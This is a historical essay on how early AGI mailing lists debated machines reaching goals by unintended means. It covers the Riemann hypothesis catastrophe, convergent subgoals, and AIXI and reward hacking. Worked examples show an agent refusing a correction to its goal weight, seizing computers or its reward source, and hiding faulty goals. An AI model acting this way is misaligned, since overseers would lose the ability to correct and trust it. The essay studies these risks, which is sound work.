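# How early AGI mailing lists argued about machines reaching goals by unintended means

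## The mailing lists, their members and the question they argued about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with broad abilities at the human level or above. In the late 1990s and the 2000s, people who hoped to build such a machine and people who feared what it would do argued about it on four email lists: Extropians, SL4, AGI and Singularity. One recurring dispute was whether a very capable machine would keep to the obvious limits of a task if nobody stated them.

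Someone who sends a robot out for coffee does not usually tell it to pay. The requirement to pay is an *implicit constraint*, a limit on how to do a task that the person setting it assumes but does not state. Stealing the coffee is an *unintended means*, a way of completing the stated task that the person would have forbidden if asked.

The worry that machines might reach goals by unintended means is older than the lists. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, which Luke Muehlhauser wrote under the screen name lukeprog (2012), places Jack Williamson's 1947 novelette *With Folded Hands* among the early treatments of the problem. Williamson's machines have orders "to serve and obey and guard men from harm", and they end up interfering in every part of human life and lobotomizing people who resist. Unlike Williamson, some of the people arguing on the lists were also trying to write an AGI program.

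### What "AGI" meant, and why people discussed it by email

The term "AGI" spread from the title of a book on machines with broad human-level abilities, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and a colleague, Cassio Pennachin, were editing around 2002. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial to keep. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The editors decided against "strong AI", the inventor Ray Kurzweil's term, partly because philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds.

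Goertzel does not claim to have been the first to use the phrase "artificial general intelligence". Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used it in a 1997 article. It had also appeared on the Extropians list by December 2001, when the entrepreneur Voss posted *Artificial General Intelligence Workshops*, inviting investors and "bright people" to hear about a company's "AGI model".

One definition of general intelligence from the AGI list is "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments". It appears in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a file of messages on the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's website. This definition measures intelligence by the goals a system achieves, but does not specify which goals those are or what happens to bystanders along the way. Anyone who accepted it therefore still needed a separate argument that an intelligent machine would behave well.

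Goertzel attributes the use of email for these discussions to embarrassment. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), he says he took a doctorate in mathematics partly because academic AI had so little to do with "real AI", and that until about 2002 he thought any attempt to build a community was hopeless. He realized only at a first small workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 how many AI researchers had AGI ambitions, and even projects, that they kept quiet about because they feared for their reputations. The first full conference followed in Memphis in 2008.

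Goertzel organized these events and has a stake in the story, but his rival Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded SL4, gives a compatible account. Yudkowsky needed printed examples of mistaken views about AI for a book chapter in 2006. In *Re: Two draft papers*, a message to several lists, Yudkowsky (2006) complained that people had mostly put these views forward in conversation or on email lists. Bill Hibbard was the exception, and Yudkowsky singled him out because he had published in a journal.

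### The four lists

The Extropians list, the oldest, began in 1991. It was hosted by the Extropy Institute, an organization of transhumanists, people who want technology to extend human life and abilities. Members discussed cryonics, nanotechnology, politics and many other subjects besides AI. The best figure for the list's size comes from the title of a thread, *Re: META: 328 subscribers*, in which Stross (2000) answered a proposal to have the server count members every hour to show which topics drove people away. Another subscriber in that discussion complained that a handful of people were sending thirty or forty posts a day, usually on the same two or three threads.

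In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson used the list for a more orderly discussion, a two-week public debate on the "singularity", the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge's term for the upheaval that smarter-than-human intelligence would bring. Hanson had first asked 34 people for written comments, and 13 supplied them, according to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, his page collecting the results.

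Yudkowsky wanted a narrower conversation. Yudkowsky (1999) announced a first attempt to the Extropians in *LIST: Singularitarians*. Every subscription required approval, and strangers were asked to send in a sample post or a reason to admit them. SL4 followed, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first message to 6 February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", after Yudkowsky's idea that most people cannot think clearly about technology that is too many levels stranger than what they already know. SL4 had moderators, and Yudkowsky (2002) called it a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" list, in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*. There is no comparable subscriber figure for SL4, but according to its chat room page, a dozen or more people would be there at any hour.

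In *my recollection of how this all got started*, one early member briefly describes what members discussed. The big topic was AGI, and an important question was whether it would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous. The member eventually came to agree, but says that some others never have.

Goertzel started the AGI and Singularity lists. He later dated both to 2004, but according to a note beneath Hibbard (2003), *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard posted a critique of Yudkowsky's institute to the AGI list on 9 May 2003. Goertzel's date is probably a year or more late, at least for the AGI list. John Rose later helped run that list, while Giulio Prisco and Amara Angelica moderated the Singularity list.

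The four lists shared many of the same members, so an argument could begin on one and continue on another. Yudkowsky sent the 2006 message about Hibbard to all four at once: SL4, the AGI list, the Extropians' successor list and a fourth list for transhumanists.

### What survives

Most messages from the Extropians list's first years are not public. Subscribers had agreed to keep them private, and publishing them now would require permission from everyone involved, which lukeprog considered nearly impossible to get. The 2012 post said the public messages began in 1998. Wei Dai, a programmer and regular on several of these lists, then checked the files and found messages from 1996 and 1997 as well, and lukeprog conceded the error. Dai put a searchable copy online, and his site also has a copy of the SL4 archive.

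Coverage of the AGI list is patchier. Hutter's file of messages is about AIXI, his mathematical definition of an ideal reward-maximizing agent with unlimited computing power. The messages have no names or dates, and rows of dots mark where somebody cut the text. Hibbard kept web copies, with commentary, of several exchanges he took part in. Some of the argument never reached an email archive because the same people also talked in chat rooms and in person.

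Yudkowsky said in 2006 that people do not expect "emails composed in thirty minutes" to meet the standard of a journal article. That seems right, so a careless sentence on SL4 is weak evidence of what its writer would have defended on reflection. The messages are still good evidence of which objections people had heard by a given date and how they answered when pressed. We could learn very little about how many members held a view by counting messages, because a few people wrote most of them.

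### Who was arguing

Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a non-profit that began in July 2000 and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists two long plans by Yudkowsky for building a superhuman machine, *The Plan to Singularity* and *Coding a Transhuman AI*, both from the first half of that year. *Creating Friendly AI* followed in 2001. "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's name for an AI designed so that its goals are good for people and stay that way. By 2006 Yudkowsky was calling the book a legitimate example of what not to do.

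Goertzel was building a system called Novamente. Up to 45 people had worked on its predecessor, Webmind, before the company behind it ran out of money in April 2001. Goertzel recruited for Novamente on SL4 the next year, reporting a team of eight, a 300-page design and about a fifth of the code (*New Novamente team members sought*, 2002). Goertzel thought the team could finish implementing and testing the system in three to five years, or in one to two with another five or ten excellent people. In the same message, Goertzel described Novamente as a "seed AI" capable of starting a "hard takeoff", meaning a program that could very quickly improve itself to far beyond human level. The schedule proved badly wrong, but it helps explain why the exchanges were heated. People who took it seriously thought they were arguing about the goals of software due within the decade.

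Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, was working on his own design in 2002. He then studied under Hutter and later co-founded DeepMind. Richard Loosemore wrote as a cognitive scientist. In a long SL4 post, *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, Loosemore (2005) argued that any workable AI would need an intelligence and, beneath it, a separate motivational system that determines what the intelligence feels compelled to do.

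Hibbard worked at the University of Wisconsin and had written the book *Super-Intelligent Machines*. He wanted machines to learn their behaviour by reinforcement, with human happiness as the reward, and wanted governments to regulate them. Yudkowsky's institute had put its trust in individual researchers. In the 2003 critique, Hibbard argued that corporations and governments would own the most powerful machines and would set the machines' values, whatever researchers intended.

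Keith Henson, an electrical engineer and co-founder of the L5 Society, which campaigned for settlements in space, brought evolutionary psychology to the discussions. Nick Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford. His 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI described the paperclip maximizer, an imagined superintelligence whose only final goal is to make more paperclips. By May 2006 Bostrom was editing *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy* Loosemore (2006) was already disputing a passage Yudkowsky had drafted for the book. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist with a company called Self-Aware Systems, joined late, around 2007, with a theory of the drives that self-improving machines would share.

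### Three questions that members ran together

Whether a machine would respect an implicit constraint is better treated as three questions, though list members asked it as one.

1. Would the machine know the unstated limit?
2. Would its choices depend on that limit?
3. Would it accept correction if people found that it had got something wrong?

The 2006 exchange between Hibbard and Yudkowsky shows how easily three questions can be confused: what a machine knows, what drives its choices, and whether its makers can correct it. Yudkowsky's chapter had imagined a superintelligence, trained to value human smiles, that fills the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard's reply was about knowledge. He said a machine better than people at recognizing human expressions would not be fooled by such pictures. Yudkowsky's retort was about what drives the machine's choices. He said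 the machine is not handed its code to look over and return if the code does the wrong thing: "The AI *is* the code." A few lines later he made a claim about correction, that once the machine is a superintelligence, its makers' frowns come too late to retrain it. Hibbard could be right about knowledge and Yudkowsky about what drives the machine's choices, and the claim about correction would still need its own argument.

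Brian Atkins had said that knowing about a desire does not by itself produce a wish to change it. Loosemore replied that a machine that fully understood how its own motives worked could override the ones its designers had built in, much as a parent who regrets shouting at a child would gladly switch off their own anger. If so, a machine's knowledge would affect its choices, and the first two questions would be less separate than they look, but Loosemore's claim needs support.

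The question of correction is older than the mailing lists. In a 1970 passage that lukeprog reprints, the mathematician I. J. Good considered the suggestion that people could always cut a dangerous machine's power. He replied that the machine might recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He therefore thought people had better keep an eye on the machine's "motivation".

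A *final goal*, which list members often called a "supergoal", is something a system pursues for its own sake. An *instrumental goal*, or "subgoal", is something it pursues only because it helps with a final goal. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome. The agent tries to maximize the expected value of that number, which is the average across possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

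AGI designers thought about goals, but goals were a small part of their worries. In May 2002 Goertzel circulated *Questions about any Would-Be AGI System* (Goertzel, 2002), a list of well over a hundred questions for anyone with an AGI design. Four are under the heading of goals, including one about whether the system has built-in basic goals and can modify them. Elsewhere Goertzel asks how much of the system's morality is learned and how much is built in. He does not ask how the system handles limits nobody has told it about.

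### A theorem and three plans

An invented example shows why the first two questions can have different answers. Someone asks a machine to prove a theorem without saying how. The machine has three plans: Plan A uses only its own computer, Plan B borrows the other machines in the building without asking, and Plan C seizes every computer it can reach. More computing power improves the chance of a proof but also strengthens the objection of the person who set the task, which is rated here from 0 to 1.

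Suppose a proof is worth 1, no proof is worth 0, and the machine's utility function gives objections a weight of *w*. A plan's expected score is then its probability of producing a proof minus *w* times the objection.

| Plan | Chance of success | Objection | Score if *w* = 0 | Score if *w* = 0.3 | Score if *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: own computer | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | **0.60** |
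| B: borrow the building's machines | 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.80 | **0.71** | 0.50 |
| C: seize every computer in reach | 0.99 | 1 | **0.99** | 0.69 | −0.01 |

With *w* at 0, the machine seizes everything. At 0.3 it takes the building's machines, and at 1 it stays on its own computer. The switches come at about 0.27 and 0.67. The machine predicts the objections perfectly in all three cases, but with *w* at 0 those predictions make no difference to its score. It is therefore not enough to reply that a machine clever enough to seize the computers would surely know that nobody wanted it to.

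Good behaviour in this example requires both an accurate estimate of the objection and enough weight on it. If the machine with *w* at 1 wrongly estimates the objection to plan C at only 0.2, it scores that plan at 0.79, above plan A's 0.60, and goes ahead with it.

In the middle column, the machine cares somewhat about objections but still takes something without asking. Anyone relying on *w* therefore has to explain how it gets its value and why that value would be high enough. Hibbard hoped training would supply it, while Yudkowsky hoped to do so by deliberate design. Loosemore would have rejected the set-up, because the machine applies its scoring rule without considering whether the rule is worth having.

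Suppose the owners notice that *w* is 0 and propose to raise it to 1 before the machine starts. Suppose also that the machine can foresee the effect of the change and that its present rule governs whether it cooperates. Accepting leads to plan A and a 0.60 chance of a proof, while refusing leads to plan C and a 0.99 chance. By its present rule, the machine does better to refuse, unless refusing would get it switched off or the owners can make the change without its cooperation. The proof is its final goal. Computers are an instrumental goal, and so, less obviously, is keeping *w* at 0. The later thesis of instrumental convergence holds that agents with very different final goals would have some such instrumental goals in common.

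## First arguments about what a machine would do with its goals, 1997 to 2001

Besides Williamson's novelette, lukeprog points to Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1*, in which a program spreads through computer networks, gathers resources and fakes its own death to grow in secret. It is unclear how many list members had read either story, but they did know the example of a machine asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. The machine takes over the resources of the Earth, or of the whole solar system, to build computers for the task, and kills everybody in the process.

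People usually credit the example to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, but the evidence is thin. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote "as I recall" beside the attribution and added that Minsky's phrasing had been slightly different. In October 2000, shortly after giving a talk that Minsky attended at a Foresight Institute gathering, Yudkowsky had reported a different version, in which the machine was working on the Goldbach conjecture, about sums of primes, and killed people to stop them interfering. An Alignment Forum wiki entry says only that the example "possibly originates" with Minsky. Minsky probably did tell a story about a machine that causes human extinction while working on a mathematical problem, but the part about turning everything into computers may come from something he said on another occasion, or from someone else.

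### A machine that can switch on its own pleasure

In *Superintelligences' motivation*, a message sent to the Extropians on 28 January, Bostrom (1997) described an "autopotent" machine, one that understands its own workings and has full power to change them. If its builders motivate it with pleasure and give it a hard physics problem, it works on the problem only because it expects pleasure from solving it. But it can produce the same pleasure directly, as intensely and for as long as it likes, so it has no reason to do any physics.

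Bostrom's remedy was to make solving the problem the machine's ultimate goal. A machine with that goal would know that feeling pleased, or falsely believing it had succeeded, would not solve the problem. Hanson (1997), in a reply also headed *Superintelligences' motivation*, offered an alternative in which the machine wants to do what you say and wants to keep wanting this. He traced the idea to Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*.

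Bostrom accepted the point the next day and sorted goals into four kinds, according to whether they concern the machine's own condition or the outside world, and whether they concern a state or the sequence of events that produced it. For example, the goal of believing a theorem concerns an internal state, while the goal of believing it as the result of checking that it is true concerns an internal sequence.

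This point matters for unintended means, although Bostrom did not make the connection. If a goal specifies only an end state, every way of reaching that state satisfies it equally. A proof found on the neighbours' hardware would not meet the goal "a proof found on this computer alone", but to write such a goal someone has to think of the bad routes beforehand, and nobody does that for an implicit constraint.

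Bostrom's remedy also has a drawback that nobody raised. It keeps the machine from cheating itself by making it care about the outside world, but it doesn't limit what the machine does there. Bostrom was asking whether an autopotent machine could function at all, not whether anyone would be safe near it.

### Atoms and impatience

That second question came up in March 1999, in a thread about Yudkowsky's plans for a self-improving AI. Billy Brown had heard many frightening stories about superintelligence and thought none came close to making sense. He thought a machine that could improve itself so quickly would move on from nanotechnology to something more exotic before anyone noticed, and he could not see it caring about "something as prosaic as its supply of atoms".

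Bostrom replied, "Why not?" He argued that if the machine would be even slightly better off with our atoms, we could all be dead unless somebody had made sure it was ethical.

Brown answered that the machine would invent its own ethics, and that these were more likely to be correct than ours. Brown also expected it to be in a hurry. It might convert a few cubic metres of matter into a computer, but it would then think a trillion times faster than a person, so moving matter on a larger scale would seem agonizingly slow. (At that speed, a day's wait is nearly three billion years of thinking time.) Brown expected it to leave, perhaps for the surface of a neutron star. Dan Clemmensen objected, in a passage that Brown quoted, that a machine in such a hurry would not spend time travelling, and that if it wanted a neutron star, it would convert the sun into one.

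Bostrom made the stronger argument. Brown was guessing at what a superintelligence would find interesting, while Bostrom's argument requires only that the machine gain a little and lose nothing. Slowness also matters little if the machine can start the work and think about something else meanwhile. Brown's remark about ethics is harder to dismiss. If a superintelligence would find the right values unaided, nobody has to make sure that it is ethical. Brown was siding with Yudkowsky on this point.

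### What Yudkowsky believed at the time

Yudkowsky wrote that month that, with enough superintelligence, he and another list member would reach "the same truth no matter what ideas we started out with". A year later he described a threshold, somewhere above the level of any living human, beyond which a mind can see "the objectively correct moral decisions".

Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence would find the right answer if there was one, but he left open whether that answer included human survival. He called how superintelligences would treat us "a fifty-fifty coinflip". In a passage that den Otter, another Extropian, quoted back at him, he said that if he and den Otter were superintelligent minds and an objective third mind decided they needed killing, they would agree and commit suicide.

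Yudkowsky accepted that there might be no objective morality for the machine to find. For that case, he meant to give it "suggestions" describing the happiest future for humanity he could specify. He wrote in September 2000 that if there was an objective morality, "the initial suggestions will get junked anyway". On this view, nobody had to worry much about unstated moral limits, because the machine would discover the real ones.

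### Den Otter and the planning error

Den Otter wanted to upload a human mind into a computer and thought building an AI was riskier. Yudkowsky (2000) began a public argument about this on 12 March in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*. Yudkowsky's plan was a "Sysop", a superintelligence that would run the solar system much as an operating system runs a computer. It would stop the solar system's inhabitants from harming each other and otherwise leave them as free as possible.

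Den Otter replied that a machine has to stay alive to do anything. Staying alive requires control over its surroundings, and other intelligent beings reduce that control. The machine would therefore rank them as threats or benefits, and would probably end up completely selfish whatever goals it started with.

Yudkowsky answered that this was like expecting an operating system to kill all its processes because it could not trust them. The Sysop would exist to serve its inhabitants, and a subgoal that interfered with that supergoal would be "simple stupidity". He also thought a superintelligence could confine the inhabitants in software they could not break out of, so they would pose no threat. Later that evening he apologized for writing "stupid" so often. He meant it technically, for reasoning too poor to be plausible at the supposed level of intelligence. Even simple planning programs of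 the day could avoid this mistake.

I think Yudkowsky was right about the Sysop, but den Otter meant his argument to apply to any goal. Five days earlier, Yudkowsky had allowed that destroying humans because they threatened the manufacture of shoes "might be a 'valid' chain of logic". In the "simple stupidity" message, he also conceded that worries about other supergoals interfering were legitimate. The planning-error argument therefore works only if the machine already has the right supergoal, and it doesn't help give the machine one.

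The last step in den Otter's argument also fails. Both writers thought survival was useful for nearly any purpose but pointless in itself, so a machine that protects itself in order to protect people has no reason to sacrifice them.

### Why would an AI want to be friendly?

In September 2000 a member called Zero Powers asked why an AI would want to be friendly to people. Yudkowsky replied on 5 September that if all supergoals are arbitrary, a superintelligence should do what people ask "for lack of anything better to do". On 6 September he told another member that, past a certain level of intelligence, "you can tell the AI what to do, but not how to do it". On 7 September Jon Reeves asked what motive a machine could have to go to the effort of exterminating billions of people. Yudkowsky said that it would have none, and that the danger was that it would see no particular difference between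 people and other matter and would use people "for spare parts".

The three replies create a problem when combined, because together they describe the machine in the Riemann example, which does what we ask by any means and treats people as spare parts. Yudkowsky proposed to avoid this by making friendliness one of the supergoals. He told Reeves that it would be there because "the programming team put it there."

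Michael Lorrey hoped that a machine made by humans would learn market principles and help people in order to earn processing power and autonomy, and that oversight systems would put down any machine that turned out psychopathic. Yudkowsky asked where the desire for independence was supposed to come from, and said that nobody can "put down" a superintelligence like a wounded pet. His first objection was too quick, because by his own account some subgoals are useful for almost any purpose. Getting processing power is surely one of them, so a machine could trade for it without wanting independence, though only while trading was the easiest way to get it.

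Eugene Leitl was losing patience with the discussion. When Yudkowsky complained that nobody was distinguishing subgoals from supergoals and that everyone was "just playing with words", Leitl replied that Yudkowsky was doing the same and asked for specifications, source code and a "killer demo". A week later he objected that "Friendly" means different things to different people.

### The Riemann hypothesis catastrophe

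*Creating Friendly AI*, a very long design document Yudkowsky wrote in June 2001, describes an AI whose supergoal is Friendliness and for which everything else has value only as a means to that goal. If someone asks it to prove the Riemann hypothesis, it tries because fulfilling requests usually serves people. If it converted the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing, to find the proof, it would kill the person who wanted it. Yudkowsky called this kind of error, in which pursuing a subgoal defeats the goal it was meant to serve, a "subgoal stomp".

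He thought this could happen in two main ways. The machine might not look far enough ahead, or might not know enough, to realize what the conversion would do to people. He proposed a check on each action that needed little computing power, such as counting the grams of matter it would affect. If the number was large, the machine would use much more computing power to work out the consequences. He also argued that a machine intelligent enough to convert the solar system would be intelligent enough to notice that doing so was not Friendly, and that programmers would first see many harmless mistakes of this type in the laboratory.

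The other way was to make the proof itself the supergoal, which he called "sheer gibbering stupidity". The programmers want the proof as a means to other ends. They want somebody to be around to hear the answer, and they do not want it badly enough to kill six billion people. Giving a machine only the task leaves out this background.

"Subgoal stomp" is a poor name for the second case, because no goal overrides another. The machine plans correctly for the goal it has, like the theorem-proving machine that gives objections a weight of zero. The second case also closely resembles what Bostrom suggested in 1997 as a cure for self-administered pleasure. Yudkowsky thought common sense would prevent the crude version, but he noticed that subtler versions were among the most common proposals from people worried about controlling AI.

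His reassurance about the laboratory holds only if the machine does not hide its mistakes. In *Frontiers of Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2000) had already asked the Extropians how they would detect an AI that was protecting a faulty goal and had realized it must hide this.

In the book, Yudkowsky returned to den Otter's point about survival under the name "convergent subgoals". He argued that most goals are better served if the future contains a capable agent with the same goal, and that the simplest way for a machine to arrange this is to survive and become more capable. He listed exceptions. A machine has no reason to continue after achieving a goal that nothing can undo, and a machine whose supergoal is to shut itself down will not try to survive. He concluded that convergent subgoals were "not a killer problem for Friendly AI", since a subgoal that contradicts the supergoal loses its value.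 He had used the same argument against den Otter, and it again assumes that Friendliness is already in place. Omohundro later worried much more about such subgoals, including resource gathering.

### Treating the written goal as a guess

Programmers make mistakes, so they need to be able to change a machine's supergoals. Yudkowsky expected the machine to resist such changes, for the same reason that the theorem-proving machine would keep *w* at 0. A machine with goals G1, G2 and G3 predicts that its future self will work towards all three if it stops the programmers from deleting G3, but only towards G1 and G2 if it lets them.

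It has no such attachment to its subgoals. If it learns that a subgoal does not lead where it thought, it drops the subgoal. Yudkowsky wanted machines to be able to discover that they were wrong about supergoals in the same way, and he called the design "external reference semantics". He compared three ways a machine could understand its aim:

- It aims at whatever its memory stores under "Friendliness". It can then succeed by storing something easier there, which is Bostrom's pleasure problem again.
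- It aims at a fixed description of Friendliness. It has no reason to cheat, but it will resist every correction.
- It aims at something outside itself that the description only approximates. Rewriting the description does not change the real target, and a correction from the programmers is information about where the target is.

He gave a numerical example. A machine is 90% confident that some action, X, is Friendly, and it has expectations about what the programmers will say in either case. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, the numbers come out like this:

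| What the programmer says about X | Worlds where X is Friendly | Worlds where X is not | Machine's new confidence that X is Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Friendly" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| "unFriendly" | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

One word from the programmer nearly settles the matter, and the machine has a reason to ask for it. In another of his examples, Friendliness could be either of two things. The machine has a 90% chance of choosing correctly if it asks the programmers and a 50% chance if it doesn't, so avoiding them makes it worse off by its own standards.

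Treating an instruction only as evidence of what people meant is an advance on the exchange with den Otter. It suits implicit constraints particularly well, because the machine would still be trying to learn any limits that people forgot to mention.

Accepting correction is not enough, however. Yudkowsky gave the example of a programmer who tells an AI to "Love thy mommy and daddy", which leads the AI to decide to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. In one version, the AI refuses to be corrected. In another, its supergoal is the programmer's satisfaction, so it plans to rewire the programmer's brain. A third version accepts the correction at once, but has already transformed the Midwest. Only the last version asks first, because it reasons that a ten-second delay would do much less harm than wrongly obliterating the Midwest.

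### What the design left open

The hardest part is getting the machine's goal to refer to the right thing. Yudkowsky warned that in a careless design the supergoals would become "mere proxies" for whatever signals could adjust them. The machine would then aim at the signals, and could achieve its goals by taking control of the keyboard. Attaching a number to a goal and calling it a probability does not prevent this. To address the problem, he proposed having the machine reason about what had caused the programmers to say what they said, but no working system implemented the proposal.

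The machine's trust in its programmers is also circular, since at first it believes they are reliable because they say so. Yudkowsky accepted this and thought it harmless as long as the programmers really were reliable. But if the machine came to believe there was a 0.2% chance that they were systematically overconfident, their word alone could not raise its confidence in a claim above 99.8%. If it caught them in a deliberate lie about something basic, it might discard nearly everything they had taught it. In 2003, Hibbard also raised the question of who the programmers work for.

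The machine's reason to accept correction also does not last forever. In the earlier example of choosing between two meanings, suppose the programmers are right 90% of the time and the machine is already 95% sure of its answer. If they tell it that it is wrong, its confidence falls to about 68%, so it carries on. That is sensible if the 95% was well founded, but if it came from a design fault, the programmers have lost their means of fixing the fault. Yudkowsky partly wanted this independence, since his ideal AI would do the Friendly thing even if every programmer was mistaken about what that was.

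Zero Powers was still unconvinced in February 2002. He argued that people had evolved a sex drive because sex leads to children, yet they had invented contraception. He asked why an AI's supergoals would fare any better once it was cleverer than its makers. Yudkowsky replied that people's ability to choose new moralities is itself a product of evolution, and that in the long run how a system changes matters more than how it starts. This explains how people could depart from what evolution had selected for, but programmers would still have to get the process of change right.

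### What Yudkowsky took back

Yudkowsky had stopped relying on objective morality by the time he wrote the book. In a glossary note for readers of his earlier work, he wrote that the proposed basis of Friendly AI was now "renormalization", roughly a system of values revising itself by its own standards.

Yudkowsky was blunter on SL4 in December 2004, when Justin Corwin posted an essay on the economic impact of AI. Corwin wanted an honest way to tell investors what AI was likely to do, and Yudkowsky suggested "Turn the solar system into paperclips." In the same message, Yudkowsky said he had been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. When he was young, his parents and others kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He thought this was false of humans, and defending himself against it had set him up to make the opposite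 mistake about machines.

That explains how he came to hold the belief. His September 2000 reply to Reeves helps show what was wrong with it. Reeves had suggested that a superintelligence would value diversity, and Yudkowsky demanded to know how that goal would get into "an arbitrary piece of source code". The same question applies to a goal of doing what is objectively right. A machine might be able to work out all moral truths and still have nothing in its code that makes it act on them.

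Yudkowsky gave up the book's approach in stages. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), published that May, gave a new account of what Friendliness should mean. In the December message to Corwin, he said he yearned for the days when he thought he "could just throw cool-seeming algorithms at the problem". He now wanted to use only algorithms whose workings he understood, within a complete theory. Two years later he was citing *Creating Friendly AI* as a mistake for others to avoid.

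## The AGI list's dispute over AIXI and moral training, 2003

By early 2003, Yudkowsky wanted a theory of machine morality before anyone built a machine that could surpass its makers. Goertzel, who was building Novamente, expected to learn what he needed by studying the system at an early stage. When they argued about this on the AGI list, Yudkowsky repeatedly cited AIXI as a case where Goertzel's method would fail.

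List members already knew about AIXI. Hutter had defined it in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (2000), and his web page for the paper lists AGI list discussions from 2002 and 2003. Goertzel explained the idea to another member, James Rogers, in November 2002.

### How AIXI chooses an action

In each cycle, AIXI outputs an action and then receives an input from its surroundings, made up of an observation and a numerical reward. In Hutter (2007), *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a report that dates from January 2003, the agent's task is to maximize the sum of its future rewards. This would be simple in principle if the agent were given a description of how its surroundings respond. AIXI is not given one, so it considers every computer program that could be producing its inputs.

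1. It discards every program that would not have produced exactly the inputs it has received, given the actions it took.
2. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2 to the power of minus the program's length in bits. A program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight.
3. It takes every possible policy, meaning a complete plan for what to do after any input. For each one it works out the total reward under each program, multiplies by that program's weight and adds up the results.
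4. It takes the action that the best policy recommends, and repeats the calculation in the next cycle.

In symbols, the policy p that AIXI follows in cycle k is

best p = arg maxₚ Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × (rₖ + rₖ₊₁ + … + rₘ)

The sum Σ runs over every program q that fits the history, ℓ(q) is the length of q, and m is the last cycle of the agent's life. The rewards rₖ to rₘ are the ones policy p would collect if q were the true environment. "Arg max" means the policy that makes the expression to its right largest.

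No computer can do this, because there are infinitely many programs to check. Hutter also defined AIXI-tl, which considers only programs up to length l that run within time t, and needs on the order of t × 2^l steps per cycle. When l is 100 bits, 2^l is more than 10^30. Goertzel therefore thought the work was more exciting in theory than in practice, though another message in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)* expresses hope that the exponent could be small enough for human-level AGI on silicon.

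The formula contains no term for what the reward is supposed to measure. Hutter explained that people would be part of the agent's environment and "want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". He included a reward for that reason, but the agent receives only the number. If a teacher enters a 1 for every sound proof, AIXI can get the 1 by finding a sound proof, by fooling the teacher with a bad one, or by taking over the keyboard, and the total is the same each way. It may well work out what the teacher wanted, but it would use that information only to predict rewards. In the earlier example of the theorem-proving machine, AIXI would predict people's objections very well but give them weight only to the extent that they reduced its reward.

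An example with invented numbers shows when this becomes dangerous. The agent gets a reward of 0.9 per cycle for honest work. Seizing the source of the reward takes 50 cycles, during which the agent gets nothing, but afterward it gets 1 per cycle. If the attempt fails, the makers switch the agent off and it gets nothing.

| Cycles left | Total from honest work | Total from a successful seizure | Chance of success at which seizure starts to pay |
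|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 50 | Never pays |
| 1,000 | 900 | 950 | 94.7% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,950 | 90.5% |

An agent with 1,000 cycles left does honest work if it puts its chance of successfully seizing the reward at 50%. If it becomes more capable and puts that chance at 97%, it seizes the reward, although its goal has not changed. People now call this *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score from the grading process without doing what the score was meant to measure.

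In his book on AIXI, Hutter accepted that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten its human teachers to get more reward, but he saw this as a difficulty with any intelligence superior to ours. Where there were no people to manipulate, he thought AIXI would probably not tamper with its own reward, much as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term harm. The comparison is weak because an agent that has secured its power supply and removed anyone who could interfere loses nothing by setting its reward to the maximum. Yudkowsky later wrote that Hutter had come to agree that AIXI would kill its users and seize the reward button, but Hutter reportedly denied ever saying so.

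### Goertzel's case for learning by experiment

In a May 2002 essay, Goertzel had argued that programming moral rules into an AGI would not work, because a complex, self-organizing system might delete the rules or reinterpret their wording (Goertzel, 2002). He also disliked Yudkowsky's plan to make Friendliness the top goal. In Goertzel's theory of mind, abstract ideas naturally sit above concrete ones, and "be good to humans" was too concrete to stay at the top once a machine began rewriting itself.

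Goertzel proposed to start with values that a programmer could define mathematically. Novamente's simplest goal was to increase the satisfaction of a component called the PleasureNode. The node responded when the system created new patterns, held a wide variety of them, or preserved old ones that had been useful. Human happiness was harder to teach because a young system would have no concept of it. Goertzel expected teachers to raise the node's pleasure directly whenever the system was around happy people, until it learned to value them.

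Goertzel thought that, in theory, an AGI could look after itself only as a means to its other goals. In practice, the team had already found that its prototypes needed self-maintenance as a goal in its own right. They had to know at once that using up all the available memory was bad, without first deriving this from the good of other living beings. A young system may therefore be unable to work out a goal for itself even when that goal is useful for almost anything, which gives some support to Goertzel's view that theory needs practice to correct it.

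When asked whether a machine would keep its values through repeated self-modification, he answered that "this is anybody's guess!" Yudkowsky thought the chance that Friendliness would go wrong in this way was fairly low, while Goertzel thought it was extremely high, and Goertzel said that nobody had a framework for deciding between the two estimates. He thought firm claims about the right route would be inappropriate until there were moderately intelligent AGIs to experiment with.

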